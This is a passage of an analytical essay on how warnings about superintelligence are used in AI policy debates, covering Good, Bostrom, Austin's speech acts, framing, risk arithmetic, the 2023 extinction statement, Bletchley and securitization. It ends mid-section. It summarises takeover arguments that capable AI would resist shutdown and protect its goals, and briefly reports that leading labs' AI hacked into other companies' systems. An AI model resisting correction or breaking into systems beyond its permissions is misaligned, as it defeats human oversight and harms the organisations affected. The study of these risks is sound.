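# How warnings about superintelligence are used in AI policy debates

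## What superintelligence warnings are and what it means to ask what they do

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best human abilities in virtually every domain. Many of the leading AI companies say they aim to build it. Since the 1950s, a handful of scientists have warned that such machines could take control of the future from humans, and recently many others have joined them, including employees of those companies. Governments now have to decide what to make of these warnings. People disagree about both the danger and how warning of it affects politics. The warnings may win attention for a problem that deserves it. They may also be used to justify measures that nobody would otherwise accept, help the companies that join in, or draw attention away from harms that AI already causes.

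The warnings concern existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Extinction alone would make a poor definition for two reasons. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, at the latest with the heat death of the universe, so the catastrophe must be dying out too early, as the philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. People could also survive in large numbers under machines that they can neither correct nor switch off, and most of those who give the warnings would consider that a comparable loss.

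A superintelligence warning is a public statement that building superintelligence could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Such warnings are easily confused with forecasts. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century. SuperintelligenceRecord's *I. J. Good* lists this statement among failed predictions. It is a forecast because it concerns a date and mentions no harm. "We will build superintelligence" is a product promise, which commits a company to a goal and gives investors a reason to fund it. A company can issue the promise and the warning together, and a more convincing promise makes the warning more pressing. Warnings about present harms, such as biased decisions, surveillance or exploited labour, are different because those who give them can point to people whom AI has already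 hurt.

Some documents are harder to classify. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies (those that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) of a real risk that AI development accelerates "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". The statement does not mention anyone dying, so a signatory could consistently deny having said anything about extinction. But it can naturally be read as a superintelligence warning, because a lasting loss of control over more capable systems is disempowerment.

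### From Good to the insiders of 2026

The idea is older than the literature about it. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) quotes the mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected the machines to take control "at some stage". Good, who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, explained how this could happen. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than its makers could, and the better machine could design a better one still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

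According to Barrat in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, people who quote this passage usually leave out the proviso and the paper's opening sentence, in which Good wrote that the survival of man depended on the early construction of such a machine. The founding text of these warnings was, on balance, an argument for building the machine soon.

Good's argument gives no reason to expect the machine to be hostile. The philosopher Nick Bostrom tried to fill that gap in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) with two further theses. He argued that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a very capable system might pursue almost any goal, including a worthless one. He also argued that almost any goal gives a system reason to acquire resources, avoid being switched off and protect its goals from alteration. Combined with an intelligence explosion, these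 theses imply a system that would resist human control without malice and be capable enough to succeed. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) criticizes the argument by dividing it into three steps and attacking each separately. The steps are an intelligence explosion, superintelligence and lethal misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its makers did not intend, with deadly results. This is a fair way to test the argument because its conclusion depends on all three steps.

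The main warnings run as follows:

- 1965: Good publishes "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", with its intelligence explosion and its proviso about control.
- 2014: Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, a book-length case that the explosion could end in catastrophe by default.
- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, issues an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful models for six months.
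- May 2023: Researchers and company heads sign a one-sentence statement that sets the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war.
- October 2025: Scientists and public figures call for a prohibition on superintelligence in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*.
- July to September 2026: Insiders take up the theme, first the employees behind *Pacing the Frontier* and then Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic with the warning reported in The National's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026).

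The people who issue these warnings have little else in common. They include academics such as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counts five Nobel laureates among the 2025 signatories, along with religious leaders and political figures of left and right. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, signed the same text as the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. Company leaders signed the 2023 extinction statement, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Those who dispute the warnings are no more united. Some are investors who think AI will make nearly everything better. Others, such as Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, think AI does grave damage now and that talk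 of a machine takeover hides it.

### What a speaker says, does and brings about

The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, in lectures published in 1962 as *How to Do Things with Words*, distinguished three acts that a single utterance usually involves. The locutionary act is saying something with a certain meaning. The illocutionary act is what the speaker does in saying it, such as stating, asking, promising or warning. The perlocutionary act is producing further effects, such as getting hearers to believe something or to do what the speaker wants. The distinction is now very widely accepted, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Langshaw Austin*, and is probably his central contribution to later work. It shows that the meaning of an utterance does not determine what the speaker is doing in saying it or what effects follow. "You'll be more punctual in the future", an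 example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts*, may be a prediction, a command or a threat, and someone who understands every word may still not know which.

Good's last statement on the subject shows how separate the three acts can be. In 1998, a society of computer engineers gave him an award and asked him for a biography, which he wrote in the third person. He recalled his old opening sentence about the survival of man and added that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'", because international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over. Barrat quotes the passage from a copy that Good's assistant, Leslie Pendleton, gave him after Good's death.

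Good said that the machines will take over because of rivalry between countries. He did not revise his argument for an intelligence explosion, which he had treated in 1965 as a reason to hurry and by 1998 saw as a reason for despair. It is less clear what he was doing in saying this. He withdrew an earlier claim, which is itself a speech act, and he made a prediction. Whether he also gave a warning is arguable, since a warning normally offers its hearers something to avoid and Good thought that people were lemmings. His statement had no effect at first. Nobody read the biography aloud at the ceremony, and probably only Pendleton knew that it existed. Barrat later printed the passage in a book subtitled *Artificial Intelligence and the End of the Human Era*, where it does serve as a warning, to readers Good never had in mind.

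### Truth, sincerity, use and effect

This raises four questions, and much of the dispute over superintelligence warnings comes from people using evidence about one question to answer another.

A warning is true if the risk is as large as the speaker claims, and sincere if the speaker believes it is. Austin treated insincerity as a flaw in a speech act that does not cancel it, so a man who promises to come to lunch with no intention of coming has still promised. Likewise, a company that warned of extinction without believing it would still have warned, and legislators might still act on the warning. A warning's effect is what changes in the audience, whether or not anyone intended the change.

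The use of a warning includes more than what Austin called the illocutionary act, the act a speaker performs in saying something. It also includes the warning's rhetorical function, meaning the purpose it serves in an argument or a political contest, whether or not it is true or sincere. Sometimes that purpose is open, as when campaigners warn in order to demand a ban, but some purposes are ones nobody would admit to. An executive may hope that a warning leads to licensing rules that small rivals cannot afford. This is not an illocutionary act, because nobody can exclude competitors just by saying "I hereby keep out my competitors".

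Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Good had no machine to sell, and there is no reason to doubt that he meant his 1965 forecast, but the century ended without an ultraintelligent machine. Sincere warnings can also be wrong, though they are harder to disprove, because most are about what could happen, and years without a disaster do not refute a claim about the size of a risk. Nor does self-interest make a statement false. A firm that sells smoke alarms profits from telling householders that old wiring starts fires, which is true, and the way to check it is to examine the wiring rather than the firm's accounts. Similarly, Coxon probably believes in the danger he resigned over, but his resignation is at most indirect evidence about the machines.

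El Louadi addresses two of the questions. He argues from the record of 2023 to 2025 that no AI system had shown sustained self-improvement, so the thesis of existential risk lacks evidence. He also argues, following Whittaker and the social theorist Shoshana Zuboff, that the thesis "functions primarily as an ideological distraction" from the concentration of wealth and computing power. In July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* said that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. That bears directly on the argument about evidence but hardly affects the argument about distraction, since whether a warning is well founded does not settle whether it crowds out other concerns.

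Claims about effect are the easiest to make without the right evidence. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars in the summer of 2020. The scholars thought that the dominant stories about AI alternate between presenting it as a threat and as a cure-all, and that the media, science fiction writers and big technology companies tell them this way to attract attention. Chubb, Reed and Cowling concluded from the interviews that these stories distract and mislead the public. The interviews are decent evidence of how informed observers see the uses of the stories, and they led to sound advice to ask who tells a story, in what genre and for what purpose. But a finding about the public requires evidence from members of the public, preferably including some who have heard the story and some who have not.

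### Framing, and the three camps

Communication researchers have more exact terms for part of this. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines framing as selecting certain features of a situation and making them prominent in a text, to promote a particular view of what the problem is, what causes it, who deserves blame and what should be done. Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)* gives the full definition. A framing effect is the change in opinion or behaviour that results from stressing some aspects of an issue over others.

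*Framing Theory*, an overview by the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman, distinguishes two sorts of frame. Equivalency frames put logically identical content in different words. In the classic experiment, people choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. Most prefer a programme that saves 200 for certain to a gamble on saving everyone. When the certain programme is described as one under which 400 die, most choose the gamble. Emphasis frames draw attention to different considerations, each of which may be relevant. Superintelligence warnings are emphasis frames, since "AI could end humanity" and "AI is costing people their jobs" are different claims that could both be true. Someone who reverses a choice because "saved" became "die" has made a mistake, but someone whose opinion shifts on hearing one of these claims may have learned of something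 that matters.

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, sort the competing frames into three camps and read one manifesto-like text for each. *The Problem* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, represents the proponents of existential risk. It describes superintelligence that pursues its own goals and wipes out humanity, deliberately or as a side effect. It also faults the laboratories for not treating the problem seriously and calls for an international "off switch" for AI development. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) represents the accelerationists. It claims that more technology can solve any material problem and warns of stagnation, which it blames on regulators and pessimists. The research philosophy (2022) of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represents the critics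 of present harms. It puts the needs of marginalized communities ahead of market demand and treats the refusal to build a harmful system as a legitimate outcome of research.

Entman's four elements are easy to find in each text, and the texts disagree at nearly every point. Andreessen's remedy is to build faster, which MIRI says would kill everyone. Oldenburg and Papyshev nevertheless argue that all three camps present the future as fixed unless the audience adopts the one prescribed remedy, and that this narrows the choices governments consider. They seem right about the narrowing, but their term "determinism" is too strong, because writers who ask governments to build an off switch must believe that governments could build one. Their evidence is also thin, with one text per camp, and they leave open how such ideas reach policymakers.

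A larger gap is that none of the texts comes from a company that builds frontier models. MIRI wants development halted, Andreessen wants it unrestricted, and DAIR's researchers want it accountable to the people it affects. An executive who promises superintelligence to investors and warns legislators that it might kill them partly fits two of these camps, and the critics question the sincerity and motives of such executives most.

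## How a warning of extinction raises the stakes of a policy question

Raising the stakes means making a policy question seem to deserve more priority, or stronger action, by enlarging what could be lost. No warning can enlarge it much further than a warning of extinction. The argument that leads from such a warning to government action has four premises, which speakers rarely set out together:

- The loss would be total and irreversible.
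- Its probability is not negligible.
- Time is short.
- Policy can change the odds.

A warning of extinction supports the conclusion that governments should give the issue priority now only if four premises hold: extinction is irreversible, it could happen, it could happen soon, and policy can change the odds. Irreversibility matters because governments usually learn from accidents and tighten the rules afterwards, which nobody could do after an extinction. If extinction could not happen, no precautions would be needed, and if the danger were real but two centuries off, a government might reasonably wait for better evidence. The premise that policy can change the odds is the easiest to overlook. I. J. Good seems to have rejected it by 1998, and a legislator who shared his despair would have no reason to vote for precautions.

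### The arithmetic of expected lives

About 8 billion people are alive today. If AI has a 1% chance of killing them all, the expected number of deaths is 80 million. A policy that cuts the risk by a tenth, from 1% to 0.9%, therefore saves 8 million expected lives. If the risk were 0.001%, cutting it by a tenth would save 8,000, which would still be a good result for most safety rules.

| Risk of extinction | Expected deaths | Expected lives saved by cutting the risk by a tenth |
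|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 million | 80 million |
| 1% | 80 million | 8 million |
| 0.001% | 80,000 | 8,000 |
| One in a billion | 8 | 0.8 |

The figures in the last column hold only if the policy works. Suppose supporters of a ban on training larger models think it would cut a 1% risk by a tenth, while opponents think it would let less careful developers take the lead and raise the risk by a tenth. Supporters expect the ban to save 8 million lives, and opponents expect it to cause 8 million deaths. If everyone then decides that the risk is 10%, both figures grow tenfold and the two sides are no closer to agreement. The calculation therefore shows how much the issue matters and how much harm a mistaken policy would do, but not which policy lowers the risk.

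The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, does a similar sum in money. American agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per head. Jones then allows for the possibility that the money achieves little. In his model the best share of national income to spend, *s*, satisfies

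*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*

where *δ* is the risk, *v* is the value of a person's remaining life measured in years of consumption (about 180), and *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With a risk of 1% and an *η* of 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.018, so a country should spend a little under 2% of its income on the problem. His central assumptions in the full model give 15.8%. He also ran the model 10 million times with varying assumptions, and the average was slightly more than 8%. In about a third of the runs, as Gilson (2026) reports, the best amount was zero, because the risk was negligible or the spending would not have worked.

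These results are striking partly because Jones gives no weight to future generations. But his estimate of how effectively spending reduces risk is mostly guesswork. He assumes that spending a whole year's national income would remove between 0% and 99% of the risk that money can remove, and he draws a value at random from that range. In his model, more spending can never raise the risk, so the model leaves out policies that backfire.

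Calculations of this kind can also favour taking the risk. In slides on the benefits of AI, Jones (2025) asks what one-time chance of killing everyone people should accept in return for much faster economic growth. On one standard assumption about how much people value extra consumption, the answer is 33%. If extra consumption matters less to people who are already comfortable, the answer falls to 2% or lower. It rises again to about 25%, even for quite cautious people, if AI would also halve death rates by curing cancer and heart disease, assuming people don't care whether cancer or AI kills them.

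Many people think a warning of extinction raises the stakes because extinction would also prevent all future lives. Longtermists, who are particularly concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well, often rely on this argument. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, object that it would justify too much. If the loss includes every possible future generation, a minuscule reduction in risk could justify cutting pensions and medical care to pay for sealed refuges, which no democratic electorate would tolerate for long.

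"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" counts mainly the deaths of Americans and uses the US government's ordinary cost-benefit methods. It proposes a ten-year programme against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, at a cost of less than $400 billion. If the programme lowered the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points, it would save 181,500 American lives in expectation, worth $646 billion even with low valuations and heavy discounting. This is a sounder basis for public spending than the longtermist argument, though it supports the AI part of the programme only weakly. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost, and the 0.1-point reduction is a judgement about the whole programme, so the calculation does not show how much the AI spending would reduce the risk.

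### The statement of May 2023

The best-known attempt to raise the stakes is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which reads in full: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The statement assumes that there is a risk and that people can reduce it. It gives no probability, date or mechanism, so someone worried about terrorists using AI to design a virus could sign it as readily as someone worried about superintelligence.

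The statement's wording is modest in that "a global priority" leaves room for others and "alongside" does not mean that the dangers are equally likely. But the word "other" puts AI, without argument, in a class of dangers for which governments already have treaties, agencies and budgets. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further and described the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War", a claim about its size, although the signatories had endorsed only a claim about its priority.

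The text offers little argument and relies on the authority of its signatories. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, signed it, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Martin Hellman, a cryptographer who has estimated the risk of nuclear war, and Angela Kane, a former United Nations (UN) High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, also signed. No leader of Meta had signed when the press release came out. The signatures are good evidence that serious people take the danger seriously, but weaker evidence of how large it is, since skill in building AI systems does not make anyone an expert on whether societies would survive them.

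The organizers wrote in the statement's preamble that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to "open up discussion" and create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared the concern. Common knowledge requires each expert to know that the others are worried too. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, the announcement on the web forum LessWrong, the organizers hoped to bring the subject "further into the overton window", the range of ideas that people can raise in mainstream politics without being dismissed.

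The May statement proposed no policy, which made it easier for people who disagreed about policy to sign. The Future of Life Institute's letter two months earlier had called for a pause, so anyone who thought a pause useless or harmful had reason not to sign it. The head of a company building frontier models could endorse the May statement without promising to change anything, and so could a campaigner who wanted that company closed.

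### From the statement to Bletchley Park

Within months, politicians were quoting the sentence in support of their own policies. On 13 September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read it out in full to the European Parliament (*2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*). She added the premise about time, saying there was a "narrowing window of opportunity" to guide the technology. She urged the Parliament to adopt the AI Act quickly, proposed a global panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and announced that Europe would open its supercomputers to start-ups to train AI models.

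The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years before the statement on extinction risk was published, so the warning did not produce the Act. At most, it gave Ursula von der Leyen a new reason to hurry. Giving start-ups more computing power is an odd response to a risk of extinction, unless one thinks European models would be safer than others.

Six weeks later, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the same sentence in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) and came closer to stating the argument. He conceded that some experts think the danger will never arise, and he told the public not to lose sleep over it. But he said leaders had a responsibility to act because the consequences would be incredibly serious, "however uncertain and unlikely these risks are", and because many of the biggest developers were themselves giving the warning. He chose "not to rush to regulate",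 because he doubted that anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. Instead he announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models. He also noted that the government had already put £100 million into an AI safety taskforce, and promised almost £1 billion for a supercomputer.

The two leaders used the same 22 words to introduce different positions, a plea for binding law in Strasbourg and a refusal to rush into it in London. Neither engaged in what scholars call securitization, which means using a threat to survival to justify measures outside normal politics.

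Sunak's other project was a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, O'Shaughnessy (2023) wrote that the warnings had already influenced the summit's agenda, which the organizers had centred on "safety" instead of privacy, labour or human rights. At the summit, Sunak repeated the comparison in a looser form, saying there was a case that AI "may pose a risk on a scale like pandemics and nuclear war" (The National, 2023).

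The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) was more cautious. In it, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, recognized a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They mentioned problems of control but did not use the word "extinction". They agreed to study the risks together and to develop national policies that might differ. A participant in *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, graded the wording "maybe B+" and thought the list of signatories was very good.

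In his closing *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak announced that Bengio would lead an international report on the science, that a group of governments and companies would work together to test models before release, and that South Korea and France would host further summits. The developers' warnings were among the reasons he gave for acting. These results were real but required little of those involved. The statement compares AI with nuclear war, but both leaders wanted to copy the IPCC, which reports on climate science and has no power to control emissions.

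### How much evidence a catastrophe needs

Sunak's phrase "however uncertain and unlikely" depends on a principle that the philosopher Huw Price defends at length in *Big bang, low bar* (2024): the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price was replying to an editorial in *Nature*, whose editors had called for an end to talk of an AI "doomsday" and dismissed "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk. He argues that the editors needed very strong evidence to set the danger aside and had none, but he does not argue that the danger is real.

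Other institutions also set the burden of proof according to the cost of error. An emergency room tests many healthy people for heart attacks, because sending one real patient home is much worse than an unnecessary test. Criminal courts let some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is the worse mistake. Price thinks that the managers of the space shuttle *Challenger* forgot this principle in January 1986. The night before the launch, engineers warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals in the booster rockets fail. A NASA official asked whether they wanted him to wait until April to launch, the managers overruled the engineers, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of disaster of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

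Price suggests commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude safety standard for AI. A one in 10 million chance of losing 8 billion people still amounts to 800 expected deaths, so the standard is not absurdly strict.

Price's argument is a good case for giving the danger attention. It is a weaker case for drastic action, because the evidence required depends on the harm of acting on a false warning as well as the harm of ignoring a true one. Investigating a danger that turns out to be imaginary wastes some money on salaries. Banning a technology because of such a danger could prevent the cures that Jones weighs against the risk, so a ban should require stronger evidence. Price seems to accept something like this, since he recommends only that people who work on present risks and people who work on long-term risks should work together.

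The classic objection to reasoning of this kind is Pascal's mugging, named after Blaise Pascal's argument that an infinite reward makes belief in God a good bet. An unarmed mugger promises his victim an astronomical reward for handing over a wallet. However little the victim believes him, the mugger can raise the promise until the expected gain exceeds the value of the wallet. If a worse possible outcome always lowered the probability needed to justify stopping a project, anyone could stop any project, including a NASA launch, by describing a terrible enough outcome.

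Price replies that decision-makers have to rely on the expertise of whoever raises the alarm, and that the probabilities claimed for AI are in any case "very far from tiny". In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Many people dispute such figures, but they are far higher than the probabilities used in Pascal's mugging. Price's reply is correct as far as it goes, but someone who relies on a probability of 5% has to defend that figure and can no longer say that the probability hardly matters because the loss would be so great.

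The expected-lives table suggests a further safeguard against Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss dominates a decision. A one-in-a-billion risk of extinction means an expected loss of 8 lives among people now alive, and nobody would reorganize an economy to prevent that. But if a quadrillion future people also count, the same risk means an expected loss of a million lives, and the problem returns. Politicians who want to use the argument without this problem therefore have good reason to count only people now alive, as Shulman and Thornley do.

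Risk analysts usually multiply the size of a loss by its probability to compare dangers. A more radical criticism is that nobody should do this calculation for existential risk from AI. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on that risk and found many bold claims with little support, including speculative calculations of when catastrophe would strike. They argue that nobody can prove or disprove these futures, only judge how plausible they are, and that researchers should examine the conditions that would have to hold before dwelling on the worst outcome.

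That is good advice for researchers, but it is less useful to a minister who has to decide this year whether to fund a testing institute, because refusing the money also implies a view about the odds. Price similarly says that there is no alternative to rough estimates when a choice cannot be avoided.

### The nuclear and pandemic comparisons

The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war helps to dispel the suspicion that the warning is a Pascal's mugging, because few people think those dangers are imaginary. It also supports the premise that policy can change the odds. In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, pointed out that countries had successfully cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war, and that the public was not thinking about pandemics before COVID-19. Both precedents partly apply to AI, because it also crosses borders, rival powers would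 have to cooperate to control it, and preparations made after a disaster would come too late.

The dangers differ in how likely they are to leave humanity unable to recover. Shulman and Thornley quote estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord for the next hundred years. He puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 5%, but the chance of one that permanently destroys humanity's prospects at about 1 in 1,000, because there would probably be survivors who could rebuild. He puts the chance of existential catastrophe at about 3% from engineered pandemics and 10% from AI. If he is right, the statement understates its case, since AI is a hundred times more likely than nuclear war to end or permanently ruin humanity's future.

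However, the evidence is strongest for the risks he rates lowest. Nuclear weapons exist, and historians can study the Cuban Missile Crisis and many false alarms. A pandemic as bad as COVID-19 comes about once a century, and that frequency alone is enough for Shulman and Thornley to justify the spending they propose on pandemics. They call their AI estimates the most speculative of the three, because no AI had human-level abilities in every area when they wrote. There is also no series of smaller AI catastrophes from which to estimate the chance of a large one.

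People also draw different lessons from the history of the nuclear bomb. Hendrycks wants conversations about AI like those physicists had before anyone built the bomb. At Bletchley, von der Leyen concluded from the same history that scientists must be independent and free to call out risks, and she took aviation as her model for safety standards (*Remarks of President von der Leyen*, 2023). Jones would like international agreements like those that restrain nuclear weapons, but he doubts that they would transfer easily to AI. Few people could start a nuclear war during the Cold War, but advanced AI might put the equivalent of the red button within reach of 8 billion. People also didn't expect nuclear weapons to bring benefits such as a cure for cancer, so giving them up meant sacrificing much less than giving up AI might.

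Jones relies most on a comparison with the pandemic. The United States in effect gave up about 4% of a year's output to limit a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those at risk, which suggests that people will pay a great deal to avoid a danger several times larger. He grants that the comparison is limited and that 4% may not have been the right amount. There is also a difference in timing and evidence, since Americans stayed home when the disease was already killing people around them and they had good reason to think that keeping apart would slow it. Governments would have to spend money to reduce the danger from superintelligence before it had killed anyone, and with much less idea of which measures would work.

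## Warnings as a case for exceptional measures, from bans to an arms race

Rishi Sunak and Ursula von der Leyen quoted the warning of extinction in 2023 to support ordinary policies, such as a testing institute and a law already before a parliament. Other people draw far more drastic conclusions from it. Some want governments to make building superintelligence a crime. Others want their own country to build it before a rival does, or want governments to threaten sabotage against any country that gets close. These proposals contradict one another, so the warning alone cannot justify any of them, and supporters often leave their other premises unstated.

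### What securitization means

Scholars of international relations call this use of a threat "securitization". Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), and *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) lists its components. A speaker tells an audience that something they value faces a threat to its existence, and that protecting it requires measures beyond conventional politics. The thing to be protected, or "referent object", was traditionally the nation-state, but it can also be a single person or all of humanity. Buzan and Wæver call it "macrosecuritization" when many smaller security concerns are organized around one global danger.

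A speaker who presents a threat in this way has made a "securitizing move". The move succeeds only if the audience accepts it. In J. L. Austin's terms, the move is something the speaker does in speaking, and acceptance is an effect that may or may not follow. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's demand for an international "off switch" is a clear example of a move that has not succeeded. Success shows only that the audience found the account of the threat persuasive, not that the threat is real.

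An audience can also believe in the threat and still reject the measure. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Seeing that risk is far from agreeing to imprison people who build advanced AI. Legislators may also be a more important audience than the public, since a ban needs their votes.

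Normal politics is the hardest idea in the theory to apply. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells adapt a scheme with three categories. Under normal politics, a government trades safety against other goods, such as growth. If it treats AI as a risk, it adds precautions and safety margins. If it treats AI as a threat, it may claim that the need to survive justifies secrecy and action without the usual constraints. Only the threat category is securitization in the original sense, though Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also use the term "risk-based securitization".

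### How American documents present AI

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells used this scheme to analyse 25 "speech acts", mostly reports, statements and articles, by American speakers with authority or influence. The speakers were government bodies, scientific and technical groups (along with a few prominent individuals), and the press, represented by CNN and *The New York Times*. For government texts, they searched executive departments' websites and kept documents that explicitly discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats. They tagged passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation", taking most from the theory and adding others after a first reading. They then counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

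A study of 25 texts found that government bodies talk about AI in two distinct ways. In President Biden's 2023 executive order, "regulation" made up 20.32% of the codings and "militarization" 1.60%. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, "regulation" made up 3.34% and "militarization" 10.67%, and the report mentioned China 696 times. Across all the texts, "regulation" appeared together with "risk" 66 times but with "threat" only 7 times. Two of the texts did not treat AI as a security matter.

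Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute the language of threat to rivalry between states and the mandates of military and defence bodies, and the language of risk to administrative agencies, which already have regulatory tools and tend to turn new worries into routine work. Scientists more often speak of humanity as a whole, partly because the dangers they describe cross borders. The first Trump administration seemed to talk more about threats and the Biden administration more about risks, but Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call this evidence inconclusive.

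They argue that securitization makes radical policies more acceptable. In 2024, for example, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended speeding up the development of artificial general intelligence through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

National security measures can still protect everyone. If the United States makes its companies guard their models against Chinese theft, it also keeps those models from terrorists. But a government that fears a rival may militarize AI, take less care in developing it or, in the extreme case, bomb the rival's data centres. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells would prefer governments to manage AI through conventional regulation. They cite Nathan Sears, who concluded that rivalry between great powers is the main reason past attempts to have dangers to humanity treated as security threats have failed.

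These conclusions go well beyond what the coding can show. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells selected government documents that discussed security or risk, so the frequency of those codes reveals little about American policy in general. A national security commission can also be expected to write about adversaries. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells report no test of whether two coders would have tagged the same passage alike. Most importantly, they studied what speakers wrote and not how audiences responded, so they can identify securitizing moves but can't tell whether those moves succeeded.

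Their treatment of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 sentence about extinction shows how much their classification depends on judgement. They place it among the texts that present AI as a threat and go beyond conventional risk management. The sentence mentions extinction and nuclear war, but it also uses the words "mitigating" and "risk" and proposes no measures. By their own criteria, it fits the language of risk at least as well.

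### Predictions that may fulfil themselves

Anton Leicht's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* uses the term differently, to mean that control over AI's development or use passes from companies and civilian officials to the national security establishment, regardless of what anyone says about threats. The Manhattan Project is at one end of his spectrum and the internet is near the other.

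In 2025, Leicht thought the evidence pointed against such a government takeover, though many people in AI policy treated it as certain. AI contracts were a tiny part of the American defence budget. When President Trump presented Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion of private money in computing power for OpenAI, he spoke almost entirely about civilian matters. The Chinese government seemed no more involved with its AI companies than with its carmakers. Private investors were already paying for rapid progress, so governments had less reason to step in than they had with the atomic bomb.

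Leicht suggests that some people who predict a takeover would gain from one. Established AI developers could build a relationship with the government that newcomers could not match, and defence firms could win lasting contracts. Safety advocates might hope that a Republican administration would accept rules for a strategic weapon that it would reject for a commercial product. Others then adapt their proposals to the future they expect. Leicht jokes, "Quick, rename the safety institute!", apparently referring to Sunak's AI Safety Institute, which had become the AI Security Institute a few weeks earlier. As more money and attention go to security, the prediction comes true without much debate about whether it should.

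He thinks that would be a bad outcome. Officials could dismiss outside experts for not having seen the secret evidence, and could make decisions about risks and benefits out of public view. Military competition could also make developers more careless. The change would be hard to reverse once companies and the Pentagon depended on it.

The mechanism is plausible, but Leicht gives no example of an official who acted because of such a prediction. A takeover could also happen because the predictions were right about AI's military importance, in which case governments would probably have stepped in without them. Part of his evidence, that current systems had fairly marginal military value, has also become dated. By September 2026, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged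 that their AI had hacked into other companies' systems. Security agencies can see why that matters without reading predictions about superintelligence. Leicht is more convincing about the quality of the debate, because people who call a policy inevitable can avoid arguing that it is good.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

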